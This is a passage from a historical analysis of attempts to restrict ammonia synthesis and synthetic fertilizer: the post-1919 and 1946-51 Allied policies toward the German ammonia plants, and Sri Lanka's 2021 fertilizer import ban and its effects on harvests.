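These payments cast doubt on the story that Bosch gave up his secrets to save his factories, because a company facing demolition could not normally charge its enemy a royalty. By November the threat must have been weak, or the French must have wanted the process very much. In 1924 Patart described the agreement to the French Senate as a purchase. He said that a group of French industrialists had asked for the process, and that the state had bought the "tour de main", the practical skill needed to use patents it already held.

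France was slow to benefit. Saint-Gobain and Air Liquide preferred a rival process invented by the Frenchman Georges Claude, who objected to the state promoting a method he considered covered in French blood. Parliament created a national nitrogen office only in April 1924, and the office's Toulouse plant first produced ammonia three years later.

### Would closing the plants have caused a famine?

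For the world as a whole, the answer is clearly no. In 1920 both works at full output could have supplied less than 1 percent of the nitrogen in the world's harvest, but Germany had much more at stake.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many Germans the plants could feed, but the figures already used for the world give a rough one. If both works had run at their end-of-war rate of 195,000 tons of nitrogen a year and sent all of it to farms, crops would have absorbed about half. That would have fed about 6 million people, assuming the feed use and waste of the 1990s and today's typical protein intake. Germans ate much less meat after the war, so the same nitrogen could have fed more of them, up to about 12 million if people had eaten all the crops directly. Germany had roughly 60 million inhabitants, so the plants could have supported perhaps a tenth to a fifth of them.

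In the spring of 1919 the true share was probably far smaller. Most of the wartime ammonia had gone into munitions, and German fields had been short of fertilizer for four years. Closing the plants would still have been a real loss to farmers, but mainly of fertilizer the plants were expected to supply later.

Germany also had substitutes. Cyanamide was the largest addition since 1913. Travis puts world output in 1914 at 120,000 tons, a quarter of it German, and Germany then increased its own production about twentyfold during the war. The crude product was about 23 percent nitrogen. Here is what Germany could have had without any Haber–Bosch ammonia, taking the pre-war figures for everything else:

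| Source | Nitrogen (tons a year) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium cyanamide | About 135,000 | Wartime peak |
| Chilean nitrate | 116,000 | German use in 1913 |
| Gasworks ammonia | 92,000 | German use in 1913 |
| Norwegian nitrate | 4,500 | German use in 1913 |
| Total | About 350,000 | |

Germany used 222,500 tons in 1913. The two domestic sources, cyanamide and gasworks ammonia, add up to about 227,000 tons, so on paper Germany could have returned to its pre-war supply without imports or any production at Oppau or Leuna.

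In practice it would have been harder. Both sources depended largely on coal, which was scarce, although a coal shortage would also have hurt Oppau, which made its hydrogen from coke. Chile had plenty of nitrate to sell. At the 1916 level of exports, the nitrate that had been going into explosives contained over 350,000 tons of nitrogen, nearly twice what the two German works could make. But Germany would have had to pay for the imports when it was short of foreign currency and owed reparations.

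Germany's food shortage in 1919 was real, but the Allied blockade, which continued until July, contributed much more to it than the ammonia supply did. Fertilizer made that summer could not have improved a harvest before 1920, while a ship carrying grain could have fed people within weeks. If the Allies had closed the plants and let Chilean nitrate in, German food would have been more expensive and farms would have recovered more slowly, but this alone would not have caused a famine.

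The same substitutes weaken the case for demolition. Cyanamide had supplied German explosives factories during the war and could have done so again. The Allies would have had to close the cyanamide works as well as Oppau and Leuna to end Germany's ability to make its own explosives, and the gasworks would still have produced some ammonia. Closures on that scale would have made the food argument much stronger.

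### Lefebure's case against the German works

In *The Riddle of the Rhine* (1921), Victor Lefebure, a British chemical warfare officer, complained that the Allies had yielded too easily to the argument that Oppau, "this great arsenal", was important mainly for peaceful purposes because of the fertilizer it would eventually make. An American naval officer who visited the plant was told on his third day that the Germans would complain to the Peace Conference if he stayed much longer. Lefebure blamed the Allies for giving their inspectors so little support.

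His main target was the I.G., the alliance of German dye companies to which BASF belonged. He wrote that it could produce for war or peace as it chose, so its capacity was a menace even if Germany did not currently intend to use it. He also saw a warning in the government's involvement in nitrogen. The German state had reportedly advanced more than ten million pounds for the Haber–Bosch works, and a government nominee sat on the board of the syndicate that sold their output. BASF's share of that syndicate was reportedly 300,000 tons a year. Patart gave the same figure in 1922 for the output the two works would soon reach, which was a third more nitrogen than all of Germany had used in 1913.

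Lefebure was right that capacity matters more than declared intentions, but he gave less weight to the time needed to convert that capacity to military use. BASF had needed about seven months to start making nitric acid for the army in 1914–15, though a second attempt would presumably have been quicker. Patart wrote in 1922 that war industry needs nitric acid more than ammonia, and that making the acid requires special installations. Inspectors who watched for new acid plants might therefore have had some warning, though some of the acid would have been for fertilizer.

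Besides firmer inspection, he proposed breaking the German monopoly by building up chemical industries in the Allied countries. This suited British dye makers, who wanted protection from German competition, but it was a serious answer to a real problem. Germany had made 87 percent of the world's synthetic dyes in 1913, and Britain had struggled to produce basic drugs during the war. Applied to nitrogen, the policy would have created a balance of power by enabling more countries to make explosives using nitrogen from the air, ending Germany's lead.

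### Why the plants survived

The need for food certainly helped Germany keep its ammonia plants, because it gave Allied officials a reason to treat ammonia synthesis as commercial. Lefebure's irritation is good evidence that they took this reason seriously, since he had no wish to flatter Bosch. However, there is no sign that anyone on the Allied side calculated how much food depended on the plants or how much nitrate Chile could supply.

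France's wish for the ammonia process is better documented, because France signed a contract that set a price for it. That wish also explains why France, the most hostile of the Allies, gave way. Patart, the official who dropped the demand for demolition, ran France's explosives agency, and his government wanted nitrogen for shells as well as for farms. The contract explains why France did not later use the treaty's closure clause, but it can't explain the treaty's wording, which the Allies had settled before Patart took office.

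Reparations gave the Allies another reason to keep German chemical works running. Invention & Technology describes the clause that let them take part of what Germany owed in dyes and other chemical products. By Gannon's account, they could claim a quarter of current dye and nitrogen production, but took on average only about 7 percent between 1920 and 1925. In a later agreement with the German companies, the Reparation Commission gave up the fixed quarter in return for favourable prices. The companies also got rid of the Allied technical inspectors, whose inspections might have made it safer to leave the plants standing.

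The difficulty of enforcement does not fully explain why the Allies left the plants open. Leuna was in unoccupied Germany, and closing it would have required German cooperation or an invasion. But Oppau was under French occupation, and the French army could have blown it up at any time. Keeping it closed would have been harder. In September 1921 an explosion destroyed most of the nitrogen works at Oppau and killed more than 550 people. BASF brought in thousands of workers from other companies and had it running again in about three months. Without a lasting ban on rebuilding, demolition would have stopped production only briefly. The explosion gave the Allies an easy opportunity to impose such a ban in territory they controlled, but they let BASF rebuild, so by then they had evidently stopped wanting the plant closed.

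Most likely, the food argument made it respectable to spare the plants, and the technology transfer made it worthwhile for France. If Bosch had only a warning of famine to offer, Oppau would have been in much more danger.

### Restriction in every country

The French demand applied only to Germany. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological weapons, points out that the treaty also imposed disarmament only on Germany. No government seems to have proposed restricting ammonia synthesis in all countries, although historians of the negotiations could easily have missed a suggestion from a scientist or a peace campaigner.

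A worldwide restriction would have gone against what the victors were doing. Travis describes large nitrogen factories planned or under construction in Britain, France and the United States when the war ended, and a race over the next several years to develop rivals to Haber–Bosch. In Italy, Luigi Casale had a small plant producing 100 kilograms of ammonia a day by the spring of 1919. The American government published its missions' reports on the German works almost in full. In 1922 Patart gave a detailed public lecture on the process using only documents of this kind. He recommended the process for countries such as France that could no longer count on controlling the seas, because it would supply a product they needed for farming in peacetime and defence in war.

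## 1946 to 1951: the Allied order to end ammonia synthesis in Germany

In March 1946 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union, which were occupying Germany, agreed through the Allied Control Council to eliminate its synthetic ammonia industry. France had demanded and then dropped the same measure in 1919. The four powers allowed the plants to keep running until Germany could import nitrogen and pay for it, but Germany never reached that point. By 1949 the Western powers had given up on closing the plants, and in 1951 they lifted the last restrictions.

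Four governments planned to end ammonia production in a country of more than 60 million people, many of them hungry, so restricting it was not unthinkable. It is harder to explain why they didn't carry out the plan. Synthetic fuel and synthetic rubber are useful comparisons because they were on the same list but were not used to grow food.

### What the plan ordered

American policy for Germany had two conflicting aims. The *Directive to Commander in Chief of United States Forces of Occupation* (1945) called for the country's industrial disarmament, but also for enough production to prevent starvation and dangerous unrest. In its plan, the Control Council tried to turn such aims into figures for each industry.

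The American military government (OMGUS) printed the text of the order in *A year of Potsdam, the German economy since the surrender* (1946). Paragraph 4 lists fourteen kinds of product for which all production equipment is "to be eliminated". Synthetic ammonia is third, after synthetic gasoline and synthetic rubber. The list also includes ball bearings, aluminium, radioactive materials and war gases.

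The same paragraph grants a delay for four of the fourteen: fuel, rubber, ammonia and bearings. Germany could keep these plants for its own needs until imports were available and it could pay for them. Paragraph 7 repeats this for ammonia and explains that the purpose was to obtain enough fertilizer for agriculture.

A table attached to the plan sets a stricter test for ending production of ammonia than of the other three. Germany could keep its plants and go on making ammonia until its exports paid for the necessary nitrogen imports "as well as for all other necessary imports". Until then, the plants could make no more than the country needed in peacetime.

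The plan also limited cyanamide, which German explosives makers could have used as a substitute if the ammonia plants had been demolished in 1919. It cut capacity for basic chemicals, including nitrogen and the carbide needed to make cyanamide, to 40 percent of the 1936 level. OMGUS called this reduction "extremely severe" because farmers needed some of the same chemicals for fertilizer.

The news seems to have caused little public alarm. A February 1946 newspaper report, *Changing German Economy*, called the progress on disarmament "enormous and heartening" and mentioned ammonia in passing, between rubber and bearings.

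Some American officials doubted the whole approach. In February 1945 Despres, the State Department's adviser on the German economy, argued in *Memorandum by the Adviser on German Economic Affairs* (1945) that keeping Germany disarmed depended mainly on enforcement. Countries that were ready to act when Germany openly rearmed needed no further safeguard, and countries that weren't ready even then were unlikely to act over something as ambiguous as a new blast furnace. This is a good objection to any control on capacity, and an ammonia plant is an even more ambiguous sign of rearmament than a blast furnace.

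OMGUS's own industry staff also wanted a much shorter list. Beyond what the Allies had agreed at Potsdam, the staff's draft of October 1945 proposed to prohibit only magnesium and to limit steel, machine tools and stockpiles of strategic materials, according to the Governmental Affairs Institute's *Study of Policy Guidance Provided for US Military Government in Germany*.

### How the planners meant to keep the food

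The planners wanted Germany to keep using nitrogen fertilizer but stop making the ammonia for it. They rejected the second premise of the benefit argument, that restricting the core technology means losing the benefit, because German farmers could buy nitrogen fertilizer made in other countries.

Ending ammonia synthesis was attractive as a disarmament measure because a Germany that imported its nitrogen would be as exposed to blockade as it had been in 1914, this time without the ammonia plants at Oppau and Leuna to fall back on. A government preparing for war could still have stockpiled imported ammonium nitrate for munitions, but the stockpile would eventually have run out, and other countries might have noticed the purchases.

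The direct cost looked bearable. OMGUS expected fuel, rubber, bearings and nitrogen to make up 14 percent of Germany's import bill in 1949, compared with 5 percent in 1936. The plan set imports at 3 billion marks, down from 4.2 billion, so the cost of these four would rise from about 210 million marks to 420 million. The increase would be roughly 3 marks a year per German at 1936 prices, and nitrogen accounted for only part of it.

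Germany still had to earn the money, and the plan cut the industries that had earned it before the war. Exports of metal products, including machinery, would fall to 37 percent of their 1936 value, and exports of chemicals to 42 percent. Coal, potash, textiles, ceramics and other consumer goods were supposed to fill much of the gap. An American report had already concluded that the problem of combining disarmament, a minimum standard of living and German payment of occupation costs was "insoluble," according to Robert Murphy, the State Department's representative with the military government (Murphy 1945, *The United States Political Adviser for Germany to the Secretary of State*).

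Germany had lost about a quarter of its farmland to Poland and the Soviet Union, and the planners expected arriving refugees to keep the population near its old level. They hoped for a diet of about 2,700 calories a day by 1949, much of it grain and potatoes. When the Control Council provisionally accepted the plan on 8 March, the French representative insisted that food imports must never exceed 1.5 billion marks, even if the population grew beyond the planned 66.5 million (Murphy, 1946, *The United States Political Adviser for Germany to the Secretary of State*). Any food needed beyond that limit would have to come from German fields.

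The condition on ammonia protected those fields, because it would have delayed the restriction until farmers had another supply of nitrogen and the marginal benefit of domestic ammonia was therefore small. The planners needed to know whether anyone had nitrogen to sell and whether Germany could buy it. They could judge this without knowing how many people synthetic nitrogen fed, which was perhaps 5 to 8 percent of the world's population in 1946.

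### Why Germany never met the condition

There was a worldwide shortage of nitrogen in 1946. Countries asked the Combined Food Board, the Allied body that allocated scarce food and fertilizer, for about 3.3 million tons of nitrogen for the 1946–47 season. Expected production was 2.4 million tons, including 200,000 from Germany and 260,000 from Japan, though officials doubted that either country could produce that much. If Germany had stopped making ammonia and tried to import the same amount of nitrogen, the world deficit could have grown from 900,000 tons to as much as 1.1 million.

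Idle plants could have supplied some of the missing nitrogen. Germany and Japan both had unused capacity. According to CropWatch, the US government's ten wartime plants could make 1.6 million tons of ammonia a year, more than twice their output at the end of the war. Officials thought full use of the government's plants would add 400,000 to 500,000 tons of nitrogen, about half the world deficit. But the plants first needed more equipment, some of it to turn raw ammonia into fertilizer farmers could spread.

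Chile would have preferred those plants to stay idle, and it also tried to restrict ammonia synthesis to protect its nitrate exports. It sold the United States about 3 million tons of nitrate during the war, and its government spent much of that time seeking American promises to restrict the plants afterwards. Washington eventually offered to consult Chile and consider its nitrate industry when disposing of them.

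Germany was short of food as well as fertilizer. The basic ration in the American zone had reached about 1,550 calories a day in January 1946. In early March, as the Control Council was finishing its plan, the United States suspended wheat shipments to the zone because of the world food crisis. The ration fell to 1,275 calories on 1 April and to 1,180 in May. Rations in the British and French zones were even lower that spring. FAO's *World Food Appraisal for 1946-47* (1946) estimates that Germans who did not live on farms ate 1,250 to 1,600 calories a day from all sources between April and June. FAO treated 2,000 as the minimum for subsistence in Europe.

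The American zone made no synthetic ammonia of its own. For the spring of 1946 it had about 16,000 tons of nitrogen, a quarter of what its farms required. Officials reserved this for oil seeds, sugar beet, vegetables and part of the potato crop, and left none for grain. They looked for more wherever they could:

- A plant at Trostberg in Bavaria resumed making cyanamide in December 1945.
- Workers began taking apart captured ammunition in July 1946. OMGUS expected about 55,000 tons of ammonium nitrate from it, containing 17,500 tons of nitrogen.
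- England sold the zone 5,000 tons of ammonium nitrate. That contained about 1,750 tons of nitrogen, less than 3 percent of the spring requirement.
- Oppau, in the French zone, began sending ammonia to a fertilizer works at Hoechst in April 1946, after months of negotiation. It supplied around 1,200 tons of nitrogen a month.

The last of these began the month after the Control Council had condemned Oppau's ammonia plant. The order caused little or none of the shortage. OMGUS blamed the low output of German chemical works mainly on the lack of coal, and trade barriers between the zones made matters worse. The prospect of eventual removal can't have encouraged anyone to invest in repairs, but no evidence shows how much difference this made.

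Closing the plants would also have cost the occupiers money. The United States had shipped 726,000 tons of food to its zone and Berlin by the end of June 1946. In another telegram, *The United States Political Adviser for Germany to the Secretary of State*, Murphy (1945) reported a warning in December 1945 from General Lucius Clay, the American deputy military governor, that his government would not pay for German food much longer. Fertilizer was one way to reduce that bill. If each extra kilogram of nitrogen had added 12 kilograms of grain, a cautious figure for fields so short of it, the 48,000 tons missing from the American zone that spring would have produced about 580,000 tons of grain. That is close to a year of wheat shipments at 50,000 tons a month, the rate the United States promised for April to June.

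The condition therefore gave governments little reason to bring about the closure of Germany's plants. Countries with nitrogen to export had other customers who were short of food, and the United States and Britain would probably have had to lend or give Germany the money for its imports.

Around 1948, FAO's *Farm Machinery and Fertilizers* reported that the world still had a serious shortage of nitrogen. Producers expected to make 11 percent more in 1948–49 than the year before, but importing countries had also raised their demands. FAO's Council asked governments to give new nitrogen plants a high priority, while the order to remove Germany's existing plants was still formally in force.

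### From elimination to freedom, 1947 to 1951

By the summer of 1947 the Control Council's plan was failing. The United States and Britain had joined their zones economically, and in August they issued the *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones* (1947). It allowed those two zones 10.7 million tons of steel a year, compared with 5.8 million for the whole country under the original plan. It restored chemical capacity to about the 1936 level but proposed no change for ammonia, fuel, rubber or bearings.

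The revised plan shows how far Germany was from meeting the condition. The two zones would need imports worth at least 2 billion dollars a year, more than half of it for food, seed and fertilizer. Their exports in 1936 had been worth about 1.75 billion dollars at 1947 prices. To pay for the imports, they would have had to export about 15 percent more than before the war, after years of bombing and with much of their trade gone.

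The main change for ammonia came in April 1949, when the three Western powers agreed on which industries to prohibit or limit in their zones. Oil and Gas Journal's *Future of German Synthetics Industry* (1949) summarizes the terms. The powers banned synthetic rubber and the manufacture of oil from coal, with a temporary exception for plants making waxes for detergents, and ordered nearly all the equipment removed or destroyed. They exempted the fuel plant at Wesseling, near Cologne, and allowed it to refine natural petroleum and make ammonia and methanol.

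The occupiers were letting a former fuel plant take up ammonia synthesis, so they could hardly have been planning to eliminate it. April 1949 is therefore the best date for when the elimination order ended in western Germany. Some restriction on ammonia must have remained, because the next agreement removed it.

In the spring of 1951, after long argument, the three governments removed all limits on ammonia production and capacity. They also lifted controls on primary aluminium, chlorine, styrene and machine tools for civilian use. The *Agreement concerning Industrial Controls*, by the Intergovernmental Study Group on Germany, kept limits on capacity in several industries, including steel, shipbuilding, fuel from coal and synthetic rubber.

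None of this applied to Leuna, which was in the Soviet zone. American observers who visited the area in 1945 found its gasoline plant running at about 15 percent of capacity for the Soviet army, according to the U.S. State Department (1945). Soviet officials told the observers that they did not plan to dismantle it. The Control Council stopped meeting in March 1948, and after that no joint body could enforce the 1946 plan there or declare its condition met.

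### Ammonia, fuel and rubber compared

Making fuel from coal is the process technically closest to making ammonia. The Bergius process combined coal with hydrogen under very high pressure, and IG Farben, which had absorbed BASF, applied what BASF had learned from building ammonia reactors. The Leuna plant made both fuel and ammonia. Synthetic rubber production shared less of this engineering, but it was also meant to free Germany from imports that an enemy navy could stop.

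| | Ammonia | Fuel from coal | Synthetic rubber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main civilian use | Fertilizer | Motor fuel | Tyres, belts, hoses |
| Possible import | Nitrogen fertilizer | Natural petroleum | Natural rubber |
| March 1946 | Eliminate once exports pay for nitrogen and all other necessary imports | Eliminate once Germany can obtain and pay for imports | Same as fuel |
| August 1947 | No change | No change | No change |
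| April 1949 | Allowed, with some limits | Banned, with minor exceptions | Banned |
| Spring 1951 | Free | Allowed, but no new capacity | Allowed, but no new capacity |

The Western powers were clearly willing to let Germany own high-pressure equipment. Inspectors who visited the idle fuel plants after the war found that Wesseling already had permission to convert some of its fuel equipment to ammonia. A converted plant could presumably be switched back, so allowing ammonia production also preserved some of the skills and machinery for making fuel. In 1949 the three powers accepted that risk and based their controls on what the equipment made. They ordered the removal of equipment for butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from Ludwigshafen, while ammonia production continued next door at Oppau.

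Nitrogen was needed for food, and it was also still scarce in 1949, when natural rubber and petroleum were available on the world market. German fuel from coal was expensive, and it used coal that neighbouring countries wanted to buy. Even in 1951 the Allies would not allow repairs to the fuel and rubber plants if that left less coal for export. Commercial motives probably mattered too, since Despres had listed removing competition with British and American exports among the attractions of weakening German industry.

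The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of ammonia's role in feeding people. The food argument was strong because German ammonia had no replacement. If nitrogen had been as easy to buy as petroleum in 1949, the Western powers might have banned German ammonia too, whatever its importance to farmers.

### Food or the Cold War?

The dates before 1950 don't fit very well with the idea that German ammonia synthesis survived because the West came to need a strong Germany against the Soviet Union.

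The special condition for ammonia was already in place in March 1946, when all four powers were still negotiating a common plan. The Soviet Union accepted the condition, although it took the hardest line on heavy industry. In December 1945 its representative, Vasily Sokolovsky, had called any heavy industry beyond the peacetime minimum a war potential, and reminded Clay that controls had failed after Versailles. But according to Murphy, he also said that the delegations did not disagree about German agriculture.

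The revision of August 1947 came after relations with the Soviet Union had broken down, and it sharply raised the limits on steel and machinery production. The Americans and British left the ammonia rule unchanged, probably because it did no immediate harm while the plants could keep running. If the Cold War had been driving policy on ammonia, this would have been a natural time to lift the rule.

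The strongest evidence that the Western powers allowed ammonia synthesis for the sake of food is their decision of April 1949. While the Soviet blockade of Berlin was still in force, they ordered the destruction of plants for making fuel and rubber but let the Wesseling plant make ammonia. A world shortage of fertilizer can explain that choice, but a wish to arm Germany against the East can't, because fuel and rubber would have been valuable in a war with the Soviet Union.

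The final step, in 1951, is different because the Cold War explains it better than the need for food does. By then the three governments were discussing a German contribution to Western defence, and the new agreement allowed Germany to exceed its steel limit when the extra steel was for that purpose. The restrictions on ammonia ended at the same time as those on many unrelated industries. These included primary aluminium, which did not add to the food supply and which the 1946 plan had banned outright, with no grace period. The need for food may still have made the decision on ammonia easier.

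The Allies postponed the elimination of German ammonia synthesis in 1946 and had abandoned it by 1949 because of the need for food. The Cold War explains why the remaining limits disappeared when they did. It may also have spared the four powers a harder decision, whether to close the plants once famine was no longer a reason to keep them. During the 1950s nitrogen became easier to buy and West German exports boomed, so Germany would probably have met the condition for closing the plants within about ten years of the plan. If the wartime alliance had lasted, the Allies could then have closed them with little loss of food.

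## 2021: Sri Lanka's ban on synthetic fertilizer

In May 2021 Sri Lanka banned imports of chemical fertilizer, and within four months almost none was arriving. The government gave health and the environment as its reasons, and it also badly needed to save foreign currency. Although security played no part, the ban matters to the benefit argument because it is the closest thing to a test of what a modern country loses when its synthetic fertilizer suddenly disappears. The next main rice harvest was 39 percent smaller than the one a year earlier. Some of that loss had other causes, and the best estimate that allows for the weather is that yields fell by about 25 percent.

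### What the government banned

President Gotabaya Rajapaksa announced the ban on 22 April 2021, his cabinet approved it on 27 April, and the finance ministry put it into law on 6 May with an import regulation that also covered pesticides, weedkillers and fungicides. An import ban would have left farmers some fertilizer in a country with its own ammonia plants, but Sri Lanka imported more than 95 percent of its supply. It was already as dependent on foreign nitrogen as the Allies had planned to make Germany in 1946.

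The government had planned a much slower change. In January 2020 Rajapaksa told parliament that he wanted farmers to switch to organic fertilizer within a decade, according to *The politics of glyphosate regulation*. In September 2020 his agriculture minister still spoke of raising the use of organic fertilizer by up to 30 percent over three years.

The main health concern was a kidney disease of unknown cause that is common in and around the north-central region. *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* (Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research and found nothing that justified a nationwide ban, although heavy fertilizer use had probably polluted groundwater with nitrate in some areas. Cost was a more urgent problem, since Sri Lanka spent about $400 million a year on fertilizer imports and subsidies and its foreign currency reserves had fallen sharply. *Trade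 Policy and Access to Intermediate Inputs* (Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, 2026) says the ban's actual purpose was to save foreign exchange. This is plausible, since the government had been banning other imports since March 2020.

The government had formally lifted the ban on most fertilizer products by July, according to Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes (2023) in *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare*, an earlier version of the same research. But it then required import licences and at first apparently issued none. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 24 November, after months of protest by farmers and pressure from plantation owners.

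### Harvests, prices and imports

Sri Lanka grows rice in two seasons. The main one, Maha, runs from September to March, and the smaller one, Yala, from April to September. FAO/WFP (2022), the report of a United Nations mission that visited every district in June and July 2022, gives these figures for paddy (unhusked rice):

| Season | Area (hectares) | Yield (tons per hectare) | Paddy (million tons) |
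|---|---|---|---|
| Maha 2020/21, before the ban | 762,000 | 4.0 | 3.06 |
| Yala 2021, harvested during the ban | 497,000 | 4.2 | 2.09 |
| Maha 2021/22, planted during the ban | 760,000 | 2.5 | 1.88 |
| Yala 2022, after the ban (forecast) | 466,000 | 2.4 | 1.12 |

The first harvest under the ban was about 13 percent above the three-year average. Farmers had planted that crop around the time the ban began and were probably still using fertilizer already in the country. The next season, the main crop's yield fell to its lowest level since 1975/76. Farmers planted as much land as before, partly because the government promised in October 2021 to compensate them for lost yields. It planned to pay 40 billion rupees (about $109 million at the mid-2022 exchange rate) to some 490,000 paddy farmers, but farmers told the mission that they had received nothing.

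The forecast for Yala 2022 was probably too low. Daily Mirror (2023) reports that the government distributed 65,500 tons of urea, a nitrogen fertilizer it had bought on Indian credit, and that the planted area then rose to 512,000 hectares. Even so, recovery was slow. In June 2023, FAO's *GIEWS Country Brief* (2023) forecast 3.8 million tons of paddy for the year, 14 percent below the five-year average.

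Maize did worse than rice, with output falling 61 percent in 2021/22 because farmers planted a third less land and harvested 42 percent less per hectare. Most maize goes to animal feed, and in several districts up to 80 percent of poultry and egg farms closed, though fuel and electricity costs also contributed. FAO/WFP describes tea production in 2022 as well below average but gives no tonnage.

Rice cost 112 rupees a kilogram in June 2021 and 246 in July 2022, when overall food prices were 91 percent higher than a year earlier. Before the ban, Sri Lanka imported 16,000 to 25,000 tons of rice a year. In the first half of 2022 it imported 472,000 tons, including 45,000 tons of food aid.

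### How much of the loss came from the ban

The ban overlapped with Sri Lanka's worst economic crisis since independence, so not all of the damage in this period can be blamed on the ban. The 2021/22 Maha crop is the best evidence of the ban's effect because most of the crisis hit farming later. Fuel became very scarce only from March 2022, and FAO/WFP found that farmers had enough to plant and harvest that crop. The rupee stayed at about 200 to the dollar until February 2022, then lost more than 40 percent of its value between March and July. The crisis therefore explains much of the rise in food prices and of what went wrong in Yala 2022, but little of the fall in Maha yields.

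Weather caused some of the damage to the Maha crop. Floods in October and November destroyed fields in several provinces, and too little rain fell in others from December to February. Ghose and colleagues estimated rice yields from satellite images going back to 2000 and calibrated the estimates against official statistics. Yields fell by a little over 30 percent before accounting for weather. Their summary of the results, VoxDev's *When an entire country loses access to fertiliser* (2026), puts the fall at about 25 percent after accounting for it.

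That 25 percent is more likely to overstate the effect of banning fertilizer than to understate it, for two reasons. First, it includes the effect of the missing weedkillers and pesticides. The FAO/WFP mission saw weeds all over the paddy fields, and nobody has worked out how much of the loss they caused. Second, it assumes that Sri Lanka could otherwise have bought its usual fertilizer. The world price of urea more than tripled during 2021 while the country's foreign currency reserves were running out, so farmers would probably have had less fertilizer that season even without a ban.

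The evidence on trade is stronger because Ghose and colleagues had comparison groups. They compared monthly imports of banned products with those of products still allowed, and found that fertilizer imports fell by more than 99 percent within four months. They also compared exporters whose crops needed the most fertilizer with other agricultural exporters. Over the following year, the first group's exports fell by 35 percent relative to the second's. The currency crisis hit both groups, so the comparison removes most of its effect. Ghose and colleagues couldn't make a similar comparison for rice because the ban covered every rice-growing district.

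In an economic model of the country's 25 districts, the ban hurt people on average as much as a 7.3 percent fall in income would have. Farmers lost 19.5 percent, while workers able to move to other industries lost 0.7 percent. These figures are much less certain than those for yields. The 2023 version of the model put the average loss at only 1.5 percent, because it represented the ban as a rise in fertilizer prices that halved use. The newer version represents it as a near-total limit on quantity, which is closer to what happened.

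The ban may not have saved foreign currency. In the model, it reduced agricultural exports by $596 million. Ghose and colleagues set this loss against $1.25 billion saved on imports, which would leave a gain, but Sri Lanka had been spending only $400 million on fertilizer, about a third of that amount. If the ban saved only $400 million, the country lost foreign currency even before it paid for extra rice.

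### Why the harvest did not fall by half or more

Sri Lanka's rice yields fell by 38 percent in the official figures and by about 25 percent after the adjustment for weather, less than the loss of synthetic nitrogen would suggest. If synthetic nitrogen feeds nearly half the world, a country that loses it might be expected to lose nearly half its harvest, and the expected loss for Sri Lankan rice would be even larger. By Drechsel and colleagues' figures, straw left on the fields supplied only 22 to 31 percent of the nitrogen the rice needed, and two-thirds of rice farmers used only chemical fertilizer. If yields had simply followed the nitrogen supply, they might have fallen by about 70 percent.

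The most important reason is probably the nitrogen left in the soil from earlier years, which crops would have used up under a longer ban. Bacteria in flooded rice fields also fix some nitrogen, and under ideal conditions they can supply over 20 percent of the nitrogen in the grain.

Farmers also found some substitutes. The share of rice farmers using organic fertilizer rose from 13 to 89 percent, but the quantities were small. It takes about 2.4 tons of good compost to replace the nitrogen in 100 kilograms of urea, and 95 percent of the farmers who started making compost couldn't produce the recommended minimum of 5 tons per hectare. Others bought fertilizer on the black market, though much of it was poor quality. Leftover stocks may have helped too, although most had probably gone into the Yala 2021 crop.

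Rice also became more valuable and farm wages fell, so it was worth putting more labor into each field. In Ghose and colleagues' model, this offset 39 percent of the loss in rice yields. They warn that field trials with a few hundred farmers miss this effect, so applying the trials' results to a national shortage would overestimate the damage.

The rice supply fell by less than the harvest did. The main crop was 1.18 million tons of paddy smaller than the year before, equivalent to about 800,000 tons of milled rice. Imports in the first half of 2022 replaced 472,000 tons, and FAO/WFP expected the country to draw another 250,000 tons from its stocks over the year, which together would cover about nine-tenths of the shortfall. Yet by mid-2022 some 6.3 million people, more than a quarter of the population, did not have secure access to food. Many of them could find rice for sale but could no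 longer afford enough food, because prices had soared and the economic crisis had cut their incomes.

### Sudden, gradual and partial restrictions

Drechsel and colleagues compared a sudden switch to organic fertilizer with one phased in from 2021 to 2025. For the sudden switch, they assumed that rice farmers would get all the compost, straw and collectable manure available in 2021. For the gradual one, they assumed that the country would also build more compost plants, collect 80 to 90 percent of its biodegradable waste and empty nearly all its septic tanks. Their cost figures imply that rice would have lacked about 54,000 tons of nitrogen a year after a sudden switch and 32,000 tons after a gradual one.

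Four years of preparation would have reduced the shortage by about two-fifths. Covering the rest with the seaweed fertilizer that Sri Lanka tried to buy from China in 2021 would have cost $159 million a year, compared with $114 million for all the urea that rice farmers had used before the ban. These figures leave out tea, coconut and rubber, which also need nitrogen.

A smaller cut in fertilizer would have done far less harm. In 2026 the war between the United States and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping, including about a third of the world's seaborne fertilizer trade. Ghose and colleagues modeled the effect on Sri Lanka of losing 36 percent of its fertilizer supply. In the model, rice yields fell by 4.7 percent, and the average loss was equivalent to 0.2 percent of income. The 2021 ban removed nearly three times as much fertilizer and caused a loss over thirty times as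 large. This result follows partly from the formula they chose for crop production, in which each further cut does more damage than the last, but real crops respond to nitrogen in much the same way.

A partial shortage also leaves a government more ways to respond. *Fertiliser supply* (Dissanayake, May 2026) describes officials in Sri Lanka using reserve stocks, subsidies and slow-release urea to keep farmers supplied. Farmers still complained of shortages and rationing.

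Sri Lanka's sudden ban was also hard to undo. When the government lifted it, urea was at record prices and importers couldn't get the bank guarantees they needed to order it. A bag that had cost farmers 1,500 rupees with the subsidy now cost 40,000 to 50,000. Several farmers told the FAO/WFP mission that they could apply only 10 to 20 percent of the nitrogen their 2022 crops needed, although chemical fertilizer had been legal again for months. A gradual reduction would have given the government a chance to see yields falling and stop while it could still buy fertilizer.

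### Why a worldwide ban would be different

Sri Lanka got through 2022 with help from countries that still had synthetic fertilizer. It imported rice grown in those countries, India supplied urea on credit, and donors paid for more fertilizer the following season. None of this help would have been available if every country had banned synthetic fertilizer at once. If cereal yields fell 25 percent worldwide, no exporter would have enough to spare, and the poorest countries and households would be the first to go without.

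Other differences would make the loss smaller. The world feeds much of its grain to animals and could divert some to people, whereas Sri Lanka's main crop was already food for people. Richer countries could also pay for a faster change in farming than a government close to default could. The Sri Lankan yields are therefore a rough guide to how yields might change in the first season of a sudden worldwide ban. They provide very little evidence about hunger under such a ban, or about the effects of a worldwide reduction that farmers had twenty years to prepare for.

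## Since 2022: fertilizer exemptions in the sanctions on Russia

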